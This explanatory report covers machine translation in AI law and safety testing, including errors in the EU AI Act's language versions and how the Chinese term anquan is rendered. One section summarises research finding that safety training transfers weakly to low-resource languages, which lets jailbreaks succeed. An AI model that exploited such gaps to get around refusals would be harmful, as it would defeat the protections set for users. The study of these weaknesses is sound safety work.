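# Machine translation in AI governance and AI safety testing

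## Where translation enters AI law, diplomacy and safety testing

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text. Today that software runs on neural networks, including the general-purpose language models behind chatbots. Machine translation matters to AI governance because most AI laws, diplomatic texts and safety tests are written in one language, usually English, while many of the people who must follow the rules or who use the models read another. A translation can change what a rule requires, what an agreement seems to promise, or how safe a model looks in a test.

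Google wrote in April 2026 that people translate about a trillion words a month with its products, which cover almost 250 languages. The distinction between translation programs and chatbots has mostly disappeared. Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and DeepL among the companies that have added language models to their translation services.

### How a neural system writes a sentence

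A translation system learns from parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. Much of the best parallel text is official. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, lists parliamentary proceedings, European Union law and United Nations documents among the usual sources.

To translate a new sentence, the system first cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its place in the whole sentence. Then it writes the translation from left to right, one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and on the words it has already written. If x is the source and y a translation of m tokens, the probability of the whole translation is

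p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

Trying every possible sentence would take too long, so most dedicated translation systems keep a few promising beginnings, extend each by a token, drop the weakest and repeat. A chatbot has no separate part for reading the source. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, models of this type work only from the text so far, which in a translation task begins with the request and the source sentence.

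Nothing in the formula checks meaning separately from likelihood. For example, the German sentence *Anbieter dürfen solche Systeme nicht vertreiben* means "Providers may not distribute such systems". Once the system has written "Providers may", both "not" and "distribute" are good English continuations. If it picks "distribute", the remaining words will follow from that choice, and the result will be a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Every extra token also multiplies the total by a number below one, so, as Stap notes, the search tends to favour short translations unless developers correct for length.

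Specialists distinguish fluency, which is whether a translation reads as natural and grammatical text, from adequacy, which is whether it preserves the meaning of the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that fluency can be judged from the translation alone, but judging adequacy requires comparing it with the source. The person who needs a translation usually cannot make that comparison.

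In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice faulty translations, using 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of them faulty, and chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish. In one faulty pair, the Spanish writer described stepping on letters and signs, but the English was about writing them. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed errors in meaning, and those with no Spanish noticed neither. Only the 36 visitors who were highly proficient in Spanish noticed both.

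Using a second model to check translations may not reliably catch errors. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual grammar and translation, found that models that translate well in well-resourced languages do little better than chance at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and tend to say that it is.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose a rule reads, "Providers must not release a high-risk system before an independent body has assessed it." The table shows five invented mistranslations of this rule, translated back into English.

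| Error | The translation, in English | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | Providers may release a high-risk system before an independent body has assessed it. | The ban becomes a permission |
| Wrong actor | Importers must not release a high-risk system before an independent body has assessed it. | The duty moves to a different company |
| Wrong technical term | Providers must not release a high-risk system before an independent body has valued it. | A safety assessment becomes a price estimate |
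| Omission | Providers must not release a high-risk system before a body has assessed it. | The provider could assess its own product |
| Framing shift | Providers can release a high-risk system once an independent body has assessed it. | The condition stays, but a ban now reads like an offer |

Anyone who has the source text can prove that a translation dropped "not" or "independent". A framing shift, which changes what a text suggests or emphasises without making any word plainly wrong, is much harder to prove. A lawyer might well consider two sentences equivalent when they differ only in framing, but a company deciding how cautious to be might read them differently.

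### How quality is measured

The most careful method is to mark errors by hand. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme (MQM), an annotator highlights each faulty stretch of text, or span, and labels its type, such as mistranslation or omission, and its severity. A formula converts these labels into a score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses a version in which a major error carries a penalty of 5 points, a minor error 1 and a punctuation error 0.1. In a lighter scheme, Error Span Annotation, annotators mark only spans and severities and enter the score directly.

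Adding up error points suits news articles better than statutes. A translation of a law that loses one negation but has no other fault would get 5 penalty points, while one that keeps every duty intact but has six awkward phrases would get 6. The first would be rated better even though it permits something the legislature banned. For legal text, the list of errors is more useful than the total.

Annotators also disagree a lot. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance and 0.667 is the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions. On two widely used sets of MQM scores, for English to German and Chinese to English, agreement fell well below that minimum, both among humans and between humans and models. For English to Maasai, which used the lighter scheme, agreement was very low whoever did the scoring. Almaghout and colleagues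 acknowledge that 0.667 may be too strict for such a subjective task.

Automatic scores cost less than human evaluation. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human translation, called the reference. COMET, a neural successor, uses the source text, the reference and the machine translation to predict the score a human would give. Quality estimation compares the machine translation with the source text alone.

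Gain and colleagues tested which inputs COMET depends on. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced the source sentence with an unrelated one. For German to English, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85. When they replaced the reference with an unrelated one, it fell to 0.43. Across all the language pairs, the wrong reference lowered the score more than ten times as much as the wrong source. A high COMET score is therefore mostly evidence that a translation resembles one person's wording, and if that person left out a "not", a machine that also leaves it out may score higher for doing so.

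Automatic scoring can also misrank translation systems. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly contest is the field's main comparison of systems, automatic scores put one system first in all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably lower (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

Language models now also score translations. Almaghout and colleagues had four models score translations that were meant to be in Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic. Under the scoring instructions, those translations should have received a zero. Human annotators gave them zeros, but the models gave them high marks. All four models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the problem may be smaller now.

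### From negotiated draft to reader

A law or international agreement starts as a draft that negotiators argue over, often in English. Translators sometimes start work while the negotiators are still changing the draft, so a late amendment can reach one language version and miss another. In the European Union, lawyer-linguists, who are trained in both law and languages, compare the versions before publication in the Official Journal. After publication, a compliance officer in Lisbon might read the Portuguese text, while an engineer in Seoul might read a machine translation of the English one.

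The EU publishes its regulations in 24 official languages. Each version is an authentic text, with the same legal force as the English. The United Nations has six official languages, and a treaty normally names its authentic texts. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters presume that a term means the same in every authentic text. If a difference remains after ordinary interpretation, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

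A mistranslation in an authentic text is therefore part of the law until somebody corrects it, and courts have to read it against the other language versions. The EU corrects such errors by corrigendum, an official notice of correction, as it has done for its AI Act. An English translation of a Chinese policy paper, by contrast, can badly mislead foreign readers but doesn't change anyone's legal duties.

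EU law and UN documents are standard training text for machine translation systems, so a term that an official translator once chose may become a system's first suggestion years later.

### Low-resource languages and refusal training

A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training models. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system built at Meta for 1,600 languages. It sets the threshold for low-resource at one million parallel documents, most of them single sentences, because translation quality shifted clearly at that point. Languages with fewer than 40,000, roughly a Bible plus one other source, are classed as extremely low-resource. These categories don't always predict quality, since some languages with almost no parallel text translate well, probably because they closely resemble a language with more.

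Models translate into such languages less well than they translate from them. Even the Meta system achieves what Alastruey and colleagues call non-trivial performance from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. A safety test that begins in English therefore starts with translation in the weaker direction.

The model under test also has difficulty with these languages. Training a language model to continue text does not specifically teach it to decline harmful requests, so developers add that behaviour afterwards. They train the model on examples of refusals, and they have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model towards the better one. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help with something it was trained to refuse.

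Most of this refusal training uses English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and repeatedly found weaker protection in low-resource languages. The causes they list include uneven coverage of languages in the original training text, too few answer comparisons in the languages themselves, and poor transfer of what the model has learned about harm. Transfer may be poor because a refusal depends on a request producing internal numbers similar to those of the harmful requests in training. A request in Hausa may produce numbers close enough for the model to answer it but too different to trigger a refusal.

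In one study in the review, researchers edited a small share of a model's weights so that it represented harmful requests in low-resource languages in the same internal region as harmful requests in well-resourced ones. Attacks then succeeded less often, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it is the main one. A model's poor command of a language can also work against attackers, since the model may be unable to give useful help of any kind.

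### From English prompt to verdict

A multilingual safety test usually starts from a list of harmful requests in English. Researchers translate the list using software, human translators, or software with human checkers. The model being tested normally answers in the language of the request. Few teams can read ten or twenty languages, so some translate the answers back into English. A judge model, a language model that labels another model's answers, then decides whether each answer is harmful. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that are harmful. The cross-lingual safety gap is the difference between the unsafe rates of two languages on the same requests.

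Translation errors in safety test prompts can make a model look more or less safe than it is. For example, an English prompt might ask how to get into a neighbour's email account without her knowledge, while the translation asks how to help the neighbour get into her own account. The model rightly helps, but a judge that evaluates the answer against the English original may still record a harmful reply. A garbled translation can also draw a confused reply, which makes the model look safer than it is. Lemofouet and colleagues note that some methods of translating safety data have trouble preserving harmful intent.

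Small errors compound when a safety test relies on translation. Suppose the test has three steps (translating the request, translating the answer back and judging it), and each preserves the right label 95% of the time. All three succeed in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Suppose also that a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in every language, and that each faulty step flips the label, whether it was harmful or harmless. An English test, which has only the judging step, would report an unsafe rate of 14%, while the translated test would report about 21%. The seven-point gap comes entirely from the method, because the model behaves identically in both tests. Real errors may not be so evenly spread. If garbled translations mostly make harmful exchanges look harmless, the same process will hide a real gap between languages.

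### Who translated

People write many published translations themselves or revise a machine's draft, a practice known as post-editing, so a strange sentence in a translated law or test is not always the software's fault. Human translation doesn't guarantee quality either. In the 2025 contest, Kocmi and colleagues found the human translations in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

An automatic score also cannot show whether a person or a machine produced a translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) raises the possibility that a judge model scores post-edited text more generously than translation from scratch, because post-edited text stays closer to the structure of the source. Some safety test sets also mix methods. Of those that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, one consists partly of machine translations that humans verified, and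 another combines translated requests, rewritten requests and requests that speakers wrote in their own language.

This report therefore attributes an error to a machine only where a source shows that a machine made it. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) state in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* that DeepL translated the exam questions they studied, so DeepL made the mistake when "wrong" in the moral sense became the French *faux* ("false"). A regulation in the Official Journal ordinarily includes no statement that a machine translated it.

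## Errors and diverging terms in the language versions of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, places duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models and for synthetic images and sound. The Official Journal published it in 24 languages on 12 July 2024. Between September 2025 and April 2026, lawyers at the Council of the EU drew up corrections to eleven of those versions. Most of the corrections concern grammar, numbering or awkward terms, but a few fix errors that reversed a rule or moved a duty to the wrong company.

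### Twenty-four originals

Drafters of EU laws often work in English or French, and translators then produce the other versions. Under the principle of equal authenticity, however, all 24 versions are authentic, and none is legally a translation of another. A company in Prague can therefore rely on the Czech text as law, and the English text does not take precedence over it. Yesiltuna (2026), who has studied the Act's vocabulary, calls the principle a legal fiction, but one that a multilingual Union needs if its law is to apply uniformly.

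All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, which creates a problem when two of them disagree. The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the last word on what EU law means, faced this problem in *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969). The European Commission had allowed member states to sell cheap butter to people on welfare. The German and Dutch texts required a coupon with the buyer's name on it, while the French and Italian texts required only a coupon that officials could link to an individual. A German recipient objected to giving the shopkeeper his name. The Court compared all four versions, considered the scheme's purpose, and chose the less intrusive reading because it was enough to achieve that purpose.

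In *Bouchereau* (1977), the Court stated the general rule that when language versions of a provision diverge, judges must interpret it by the purpose and general scheme of the rules it belongs to. In *CILFIT* (1982), it held that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the Court conceded that comparing all 24 versions is a lot to expect of a national judge. It held that the highest national courts need not examine every version but must take account of differences they know about, especially ones the parties have pointed out.

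The Court doesn't formally decide by counting language versions, and it has held that no single version can override the others. In practice, when one version differs from the rest, the Court usually follows the others, and anyone who relied on the differing version usually loses. In *Lubella* (1996), the German text of an import regulation referred to sweet cherries where other versions referred to sour ones, and the Court interpreted the German text to match the others.

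Equal authenticity exists so that people can rely on the law in their own language, but under the Court's approach they can't fully do so. The usual reply is that a rule with one meaning in Austria and another in Portugal would not be a common rule. That reply seems right for customs duties on cherries, but it is weaker when a company faces a large fine. In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), the Court held that a member state could not enforce obligations in EU legislation against individuals before the EU had published that legislation in the state's language. A company fined over a duty that its own language version assigned to someone else might well cite *Skoma-Lux*, although that judgment concerned a missing text rather than a faulty one.

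### From Council document to Official Journal

The corrections start with the legal service of the Council of the European Union, where national governments sit. The first batch, in the Council's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025), went out on 17 September 2025 and covers nine languages. Three more Council documents followed under the same title, one in December 2025 for Dutch and Slovenian, one in March 2026 for Czech, and one in April 2026 for Spanish and Dutch. The April document only fixes numbering, such as two consecutive paragraphs of the Dutch Article 73 that were both numbered 11.

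All four documents follow a procedure for "obvious errors" that goes back to a 1975 Council paper. The Council also sends the corrections to the European Parliament, and member states have eight days to comment, or three for the December batch. For each error, the document gives the wrong passage and then the correct one.

The Official Journal of the European Union published the German and Spanish corrections from the September batch on 9 October 2025, under the number 2025/90802. The *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) and the *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* use the same wording as the Council document. The Dutch and Czech corrections described below, and the later Slovenian ones, are given as the Council circulated them for comment.

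These errors remained after an earlier round of checking. The Dutch text of the position Parliament adopted in 2024, the European Union's *verordening artificiële intelligentie*, carries a notice that the legal and linguistic revision was not yet complete. DataGuidance's *EU: Parliament publishes corrigendum on its position on AI Act* (2024) reported that Parliament issued a corrigendum in April 2024 that fixed language and numbering before publication.

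### A missing "not" in German

Article 3(40) of the Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one that sorts people into categories based on their biometric data, such as a face or a fingerprint. The English version excludes a system that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Recital 16, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, gives the example of a filter in an online shop that classifies a customer's facial features so that she can preview a product on herself.

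The English exception begins with "unless". The German version uses *sofern* ("provided that"), which needs a *nicht* ("not") to mean the same thing. The text published in July 2024 omitted the *nicht*, so it covered a system "sofern es sich um eine Nebenfunktion" of another service "handelt" (provided that it *is* an ancillary function). The corrigendum adds the missing word.

The table shows which systems the definition covers in each version.

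| Ancillary to another service? | Strictly necessary? | English | German, July 2024 | Corrected German, read word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Yes | No | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| No | Yes | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| No | No | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The July 2024 text was wrong in every row. The corrected text is better but still clumsy, because the added *nicht* appears only in the first half of the condition. On a strict reading, the German definition now covers systems that are not ancillary and are strictly necessary, which is an odd class to regulate. Applying *nicht* to the whole condition gives the English meaning, and a court that compared the versions would almost certainly read it that way. The ordinary German phrase for "unless", *es sei denn*, would have avoided the ambiguity.

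The definition matters because a ban depends on it. Under Recital 30 (reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 30*, 2024), the Act should prohibit biometric categorisation systems that infer such things as political opinions, trade union membership, religious beliefs, race or sexual orientation. The July 2024 German definition of a biometric categorisation system covered the filter in the online shop but not a stand-alone program that guessed people's politics from their faces.

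The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and the correction came on 9 October. For the eight months in between, the ban was in force but the definition in the German text left out its main targets. A German court would very probably have supplied the missing word, since the exception makes no sense without it. But a company's lawyer who worked only from the German text could have read it correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

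### Deployers and operators

The Act divides responsibility mainly between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work. The term "operator" covers both, along with importers, distributors and a few others.

The German version translates "deployer" as *Betreiber* and "operator" as *Akteur*. But *Betreiber* is also the everyday German word for "operator", and Yesiltuna notes that it is common in German technical law. Translating "operators" as *Betreiber* is therefore correct by the dictionary but legally wrong, because the word means "deployers" in the Act.

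The German text of 2024 mistakenly used *Betreiber* ("deployers") for "operators" in Article 111(2), the transitional rule for older systems. Under this rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date (originally 2 August 2026) only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the German version gave the grace period to an employer that used an old recruitment system but not to the firm that had built it. The corrigendum substitutes *Akteure in Bezug auf* ("operators in relation to"). It makes the same change in recital 177, where the German text had made only deployers responsible for bringing certain public-sector systems into line by 2030.

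The provision changed again in July 2026, when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that delays and simplifies parts of the AI Act. The law, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), replaced Article 111(2) and tied the cut-off to the start of the high-risk rules, which it postponed. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under EU product safety laws.

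The new paragraph in the German version correctly uses *Akteure* (European Union, 2026), but the old error recurs elsewhere in the same law. A new Article 75a lets the Commission's AI Office inspect companies. In the English version, its officials may enter the premises of "the operator concerned". In the German version, they may enter those *des betreffenden Betreibers*, "of the deployer concerned", even though an earlier sentence of the same paragraph uses *Akteur* where the English has "operator".

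Read literally, the German text gives the officials no right to enter a provider's offices, even though the AI Office's exclusive powers are mainly over providers. Those powers cover deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same company. Here too, the Court's method would most likely lead it to read the rule as covering providers. The EU repeated this mistake nine months after correcting it.

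The Omnibus left most of the other corrected passages unchanged. In the list of definitions, it rewrote only "safety component" and added two terms for company sizes. The German definition of biometric categorisation therefore still depends on the corrigendum.

### A Dutch explanation and a Czech duty

The Act restricts police use of live facial recognition and similar technology in publicly accessible spaces. Recital 19 explains what counts as such a space. In Dutch, its second-to-last sentence read: "Onlineruimten vallen onder het toepassingsgebied, omdat het geen fysieke ruimten zijn" ("Online spaces fall within the scope, because they are not physical spaces"). The Council's December document inserts *niet* ("not"), so that online spaces fall outside the scope.

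On its face, the error extended the police restrictions to live streams and video calls. It did less damage than the missing *nicht* in German, for two reasons. First, the sentence includes online spaces because they are not physical, which contradicts the definition in Article 3(44), since that covers only physical places. Second, recitals have no binding force, and in *Nilsson* (1998) the Court held that nobody can use one to depart from the provisions of a law. Even so, many readers look to recitals for a plain explanation of a definition, and the Dutch version of this one misstated the definition's scope for at least seventeen months.

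The Czech error assigned a binding duty to the wrong party. High-risk systems must automatically record events while they run, so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened. In English, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers to keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months. The Czech Article 19(1) placed this duty on *uživatelé* ("users"). The Council's March document changes the word to *poskytovatelé* ("providers").

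A Czech software company could have concluded from the uncorrected text that Article 19 did not require it to keep logs. Its customers would have had the duty twice, because Article 26 already requires deployers to keep the logs under their control. The mistake probably did no harm, since the Council circulated the correction before the duty applied to anyone, and the Omnibus has since postponed the duty to December 2027 at the earliest.

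The word *uživatelé* ("users") looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, perhaps from the parallel duty for users, though the Council document doesn't explain the error. The Commission's 2021 proposal used "user" where the final Act uses "deployer", which the Czech version now translates as *zavádějící subjekt*, roughly "introducing entity".

The correction also leaves a smaller difference between the Czech and English texts. In English, providers keep "the logs referred to in Article 12(1)", while in Czech the phrase "referred to in Article 12(1)" describes the systems instead of the logs. This makes no practical difference, because Article 12(1) covers every high-risk system. The other Czech corrections are minor fixes to some verb endings, a garbled heading and a doubled full stop.

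### Swedish, Hungarian, Slovenian and Spanish

The Swedish version mistranslated the definition of a provider. In English, the definition includes someone that "has an AI system or a general-purpose AI model developed" and markets it under its own name. Here "has developed" means commissioning the work, but eight words separate "has" from "developed". The Swedish text had only *har*, which means "has" in the sense of owning. The correction is *låter utveckla*, "has something developed".

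The earlier wording would make a shop a provider if it bought a finished chatbot and sold it under its own brand, even though nobody had developed the chatbot on its behalf. The error matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 25 already treats a company that puts its name on such a system as the provider.

The Hungarian correction is the longest in the September batch and concerns a single term. Companies must notify the authorities of a "serious incident", such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. The Hungarian version called this a *súlyos váratlan esemény*, a "serious unexpected event". The Council's September document replaces it with *súlyos incidens* in ten places, counting the whole of Article 73 on reporting as one, and with *incidens* alone in an eleventh.

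The word "unexpected" might have let a provider argue that it did not have to report a harm its own risk assessment had predicted. The argument was not very strong, because the definition also covered malfunctions. But Article 73 sets short deadlines (15 days in general, ten after a death and two for the most serious disruptions), and a company that spent the first week debating the word could easily miss one.

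The Slovenian version needed two batches of corrections. The most serious error in the September batch was in Article 17, which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. Point (b) should require procedures for designing a high-risk system and for controlling and verifying that design. The Slovenian point (b) instead required procedures for development, quality control and quality assurance, which the English version requires in point (c). The design requirement was missing, so a provider working through the Slovenian list would not have found it.

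The December batch deals with the vocabulary of general-purpose models:

| English term | Slovenian text of 2024 | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| high-impact capabilities | capabilities of high efficiency | capabilities with a large impact |
| generality | general usefulness | generality |
| benchmarks | performance criteria | reference values |
| model architecture | model structure | model architecture |

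Of these, "high efficiency" is the most misleading. The Act uses high-impact capabilities to decide which models carry systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market. An engineer would call a model efficient if it did a lot with little computing power, but the Act treats large amounts of computing power as a sign of risk. "General usefulness" is more accurate, but "general" in the Act refers to the range of tasks a model can perform, and a narrow tool can be useful to nearly everyone.

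The December document also contradicts itself. Its first item replaces the phrase for "high-impact capabilities" in recital 111, but the corrected sentence from that recital in its fifth item still contains the old phrase.

The 2024 Spanish text called a deepfake an *ultrasuplantación*. The corrigendum changes the term to *ultrafalsificación*, from the word for forgery. *Suplantación* means impersonation, so the old term suggested a fake person, but the Act's definition also covers objects, places and events. The definition did not change, so the legal effect is slight. However, a newspaper that published a synthetic picture of a flood might not have thought of it as an *ultrasuplantación*, and so might have missed the duty to disclose it. The corrected sentence in Article 50(4) still repeats a word (*para para*).

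### The computing threshold

Numbers can also be wrong in some language versions. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers of such models have extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The September batch corrects Article 51(2) in the Irish, Slovak and Swedish versions.

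The Irish text had "10^25", with a caret instead of a raised exponent. Programmers write powers that way, but other readers may not recognise it. In Slovak and Swedish, the incorrect and correct sentences contain the same words and digits, so the error must have been typographical. Most likely the exponent was not raised, so 10²⁵ appeared as 1025.

Readers are unlikely to have taken the figure of 1,025 literally. An ordinary phone performs billions of calculations a second, so a threshold that low would cover every general-purpose model. The error matters more for software. Programs that copy text from a web page or a PDF often flatten superscripts, so even a page that prints 10²⁵ correctly can reach a translation system as "1025". The system will then include the wrong number in an otherwise correct translation.

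### One role, many names

Versions can also differ without any of them being wrong. The clearest example is "deployer", which was a new term for both translators and lawyers. According to Yesiltuna, it had appeared in EU legislation only once before, in a non-binding recital of the Payment Services Directive.

Parliament introduced the term "deployer" during the negotiations to replace "user". One argument on record was that people in AI already said "deployer", and that "user" would clash with other laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Yesiltuna finds this reasoning incomplete. The GDPR doesn't define "user" and contains the word only three times, all in recitals. The more serious overlaps are with product safety laws, which already use terms such as "end user" and "professional user".

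The table is based mainly on Yesiltuna's comparison. The Hungarian term comes from the Council's September document.

| Language | Term for "deployer" | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | *deployer* | The English word |
| French | *déployeur* | Adapted from the English |
| Spanish | *responsable del despliegue* | Person responsible for deployment |
| Portuguese | *responsável pela implantação* | Person responsible for implementation |
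| Croatian | *subjekt koji uvodi sustav* | Entity that introduces the system |
| Hungarian | *alkalmazó* | One who applies |
| German | *Betreiber* | Operator |
| Dutch | *gebruiksverantwoordelijke* | Party responsible for use |

These terms all have the same legal definition but different connotations. The Dutch word is modelled on the Dutch term for a data controller under the GDPR, so a compliance officer can see at once what sort of role it describes. An Italian reader can infer very little from the Italian word. The Spanish and Dutch terms contain the idea of responsibility, so a hospital or bank might think it is the party mainly answerable for the system, although the Act places most of the duties on the provider. A corrigendum will not fix these differences in framing, because they are not errors.

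The differences grow when software translates one of these versions back into English. *Betreiber*, the German version's word for "deployer", will usually become "operator", which is a wider category in the English version of the Act. A reader in Seoul using a machine translation of a German commentary may therefore think that a deployer's duty also applies to importers and distributors. The translation would be fluent and would even appear to use the Act's official English terms.

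Countries outside the EU also have to choose a term. Turkey is a candidate for EU membership and belongs to a customs union with the EU, and Yesiltuna expects it to follow the Act's framework. Turkish legal writing and a first legislative proposal have so far used several words for "deployer", among them *kullanıcı* ("user"), *dağıtıcı* ("distributor") and *konuşlandırıcı* (from a verb for stationing or deploying). *Kullanıcı* corresponds to the term the EU abandoned. *Dağıtıcı* is worse, because the Act treats distributors as a separate role with its own duties. Yesiltuna suggests *uygulayıcı* ("implementer") or one of two phrases modelled on the Spanish and Dutch terms, *uygulama sorumlusu* and *kullanım sorumlusu*, which emphasise responsibility for how the system is used.

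### "Accuracy" and "robustness"

Every language version refers to the same definition of "deployer", but the Act does not define "accuracy" or "robustness", although Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of both. *Do Differences in the Language Versions of the AI Act Lead to ...* (2025), a paper from the IRIS 2025 symposium on legal informatics, compares the official versions on these two words to determine whether the differences affect technical requirements and legal assessments. The Act's length makes it hard to keep all 24 versions consistent, as the German version alone runs to about 80,000 words.

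The Spanish Article 15 has *precisión* where the English has "accuracy". The choice of word matters in practice because "accuracy" has a technical meaning as well as an everyday one. In machine learning, accuracy is the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, while precision is the share of flagged cases that the system was right to flag.

Suppose a system checks 1,000 benefit claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. It flags 40 claims, 20 of them fraudulent. Its accuracy is 95%, because it classified 950 claims correctly (20 fraudulent and 930 honest). Its precision is 50%, because half the people it flagged had done nothing wrong. An engineer in Madrid could report 50% and one in Dublin 95% for the same system, each giving the figure that Article 15 seems to call for.

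Lawyers would probably read both words in the everyday sense of "being right". Article 15 also reduces the risk of confusion by requiring the provider to state which measures it used as well as the results. The ambiguity is more dangerous when someone passes on only the number, for example in a summary table translated from Spanish.

### What caused the errors

The corrigenda do not state what caused any of the errors, whether a translator, a piece of software or a stage of the process. The only evidence of the cause is the wording itself and what is publicly known about how the institutions translate.

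The European Commission has run its own neural machine translation system, eTranslation, since 2017, and trained it largely on the EU's archive of past translations. Translators at the EU institutions work in editing programs that can suggest either new machine output or a stored translation of the same or a similar sentence, taken from a database called a translation memory. The translator accepts, changes or ignores the suggestion. The published Act doesn't show whether eTranslation was used to translate it, or how much.

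Some of the errors point to particular mechanisms. The Swedish *har* results when a person or machine translates the English sentence from left to right and loses track of its verb. The error in the Slovenian Article 17 looks like copying. Points (b) and (c) are nearly identical in English, so a translation memory could have suggested the text of one for the other, or a tired translator could have copied it by mistake. The German *Betreiber* is the natural choice for any translator, human or machine, who isn't following the Act's glossary.

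The two lost negations are the least informative about how the errors arose, because neural systems and people both drop "not", and a late edit can also remove it. None of these errors is good evidence of machine translation, so it would be a mistake to present the AI Act as a case of software introducing errors into a law.

The errors may still affect future machine translation. The Official Journal does not alter pages after publication, so the German text of July 2024 remains available with its faulty definition, and the corrigendum is a separate document. Anyone who builds a training set from the original pages will pair the English "unless" with a German sentence that has the opposite meaning. One bad pair among many millions will hardly change how a neural system translates in general. It could do more harm in a translation memory, which looks for earlier sentences that match the new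 one. When a later law or guideline repeats the definition of biometric categorisation, the program could offer the German sentence without the *nicht*, marked as a perfect match from an official source.

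## One Chinese word for safety and security in AI policy texts

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually refers to protection from accidents and faults, and "security" to protection from attackers. The Chinese terms for food safety, workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security all use *anquan*. A translator of a Chinese AI policy must therefore choose between the two English words or print both.

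In most fields, context shows whether to translate the word as "safety" or "security". The choice is harder for AI because "AI safety" has taken on a narrower sense in English. Many researchers use it to mean preventing catastrophes, such as a model escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. "AI security" suggests hackers, spies and the state. In February 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, classed AI risks under public security, alongside workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). An English summary of that list needs both words, and the list doesn't make clear which one to use for AI.

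### The official English of the Chinese framework

On 9 September 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, a non-binding guide to the risks of AI and ways to reduce them. TC260 supplied the English text itself, so the "safety" in the title is an official choice. The body of that text switches between "safety", "security" and "safety and security".

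Some of the switches between "safety" and "security" follow English habit, as in "national security", but others produce odd results. Under the heading "AI's inherent safety risks", TC260 lists hallucination and bias, but also the danger that other countries will restrict exports of chips and software. Few English speakers would call an export ban a safety risk, but it is an ordinary *anquan* risk because the word also covers security of supply. The paragraph on "content safety" covers false information, privacy leaks, and threats to national security and "ideological security", though an English reader might expect it to be about shielding children from violent pictures. TC260 puts the possibility that AI might copy itself and try to seize control from humans under ethics, though this is what many English-speaking researchers mean by AI safety.

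Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. TC260 issued it as a single document with the English after the Chinese (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, 2025), and the English title again used "safety". Some English accounts still changed the word to "security", including GMT8 Press' *"Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released* (2025). Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, used the official title, but the same page links to an earlier headline about a "security governance framework". A reader who sees both names could easily think that China has two frameworks.

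At least one of these renamings probably came from a machine. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025), a summary on a civil-society website, contains the words "ChatGPT said:" above its first paragraph. The chatbot may have translated *anquan* as "security" itself, or it may have summarised an English article that already used that translation. This one case is not enough to show how translation software usually handles the word.

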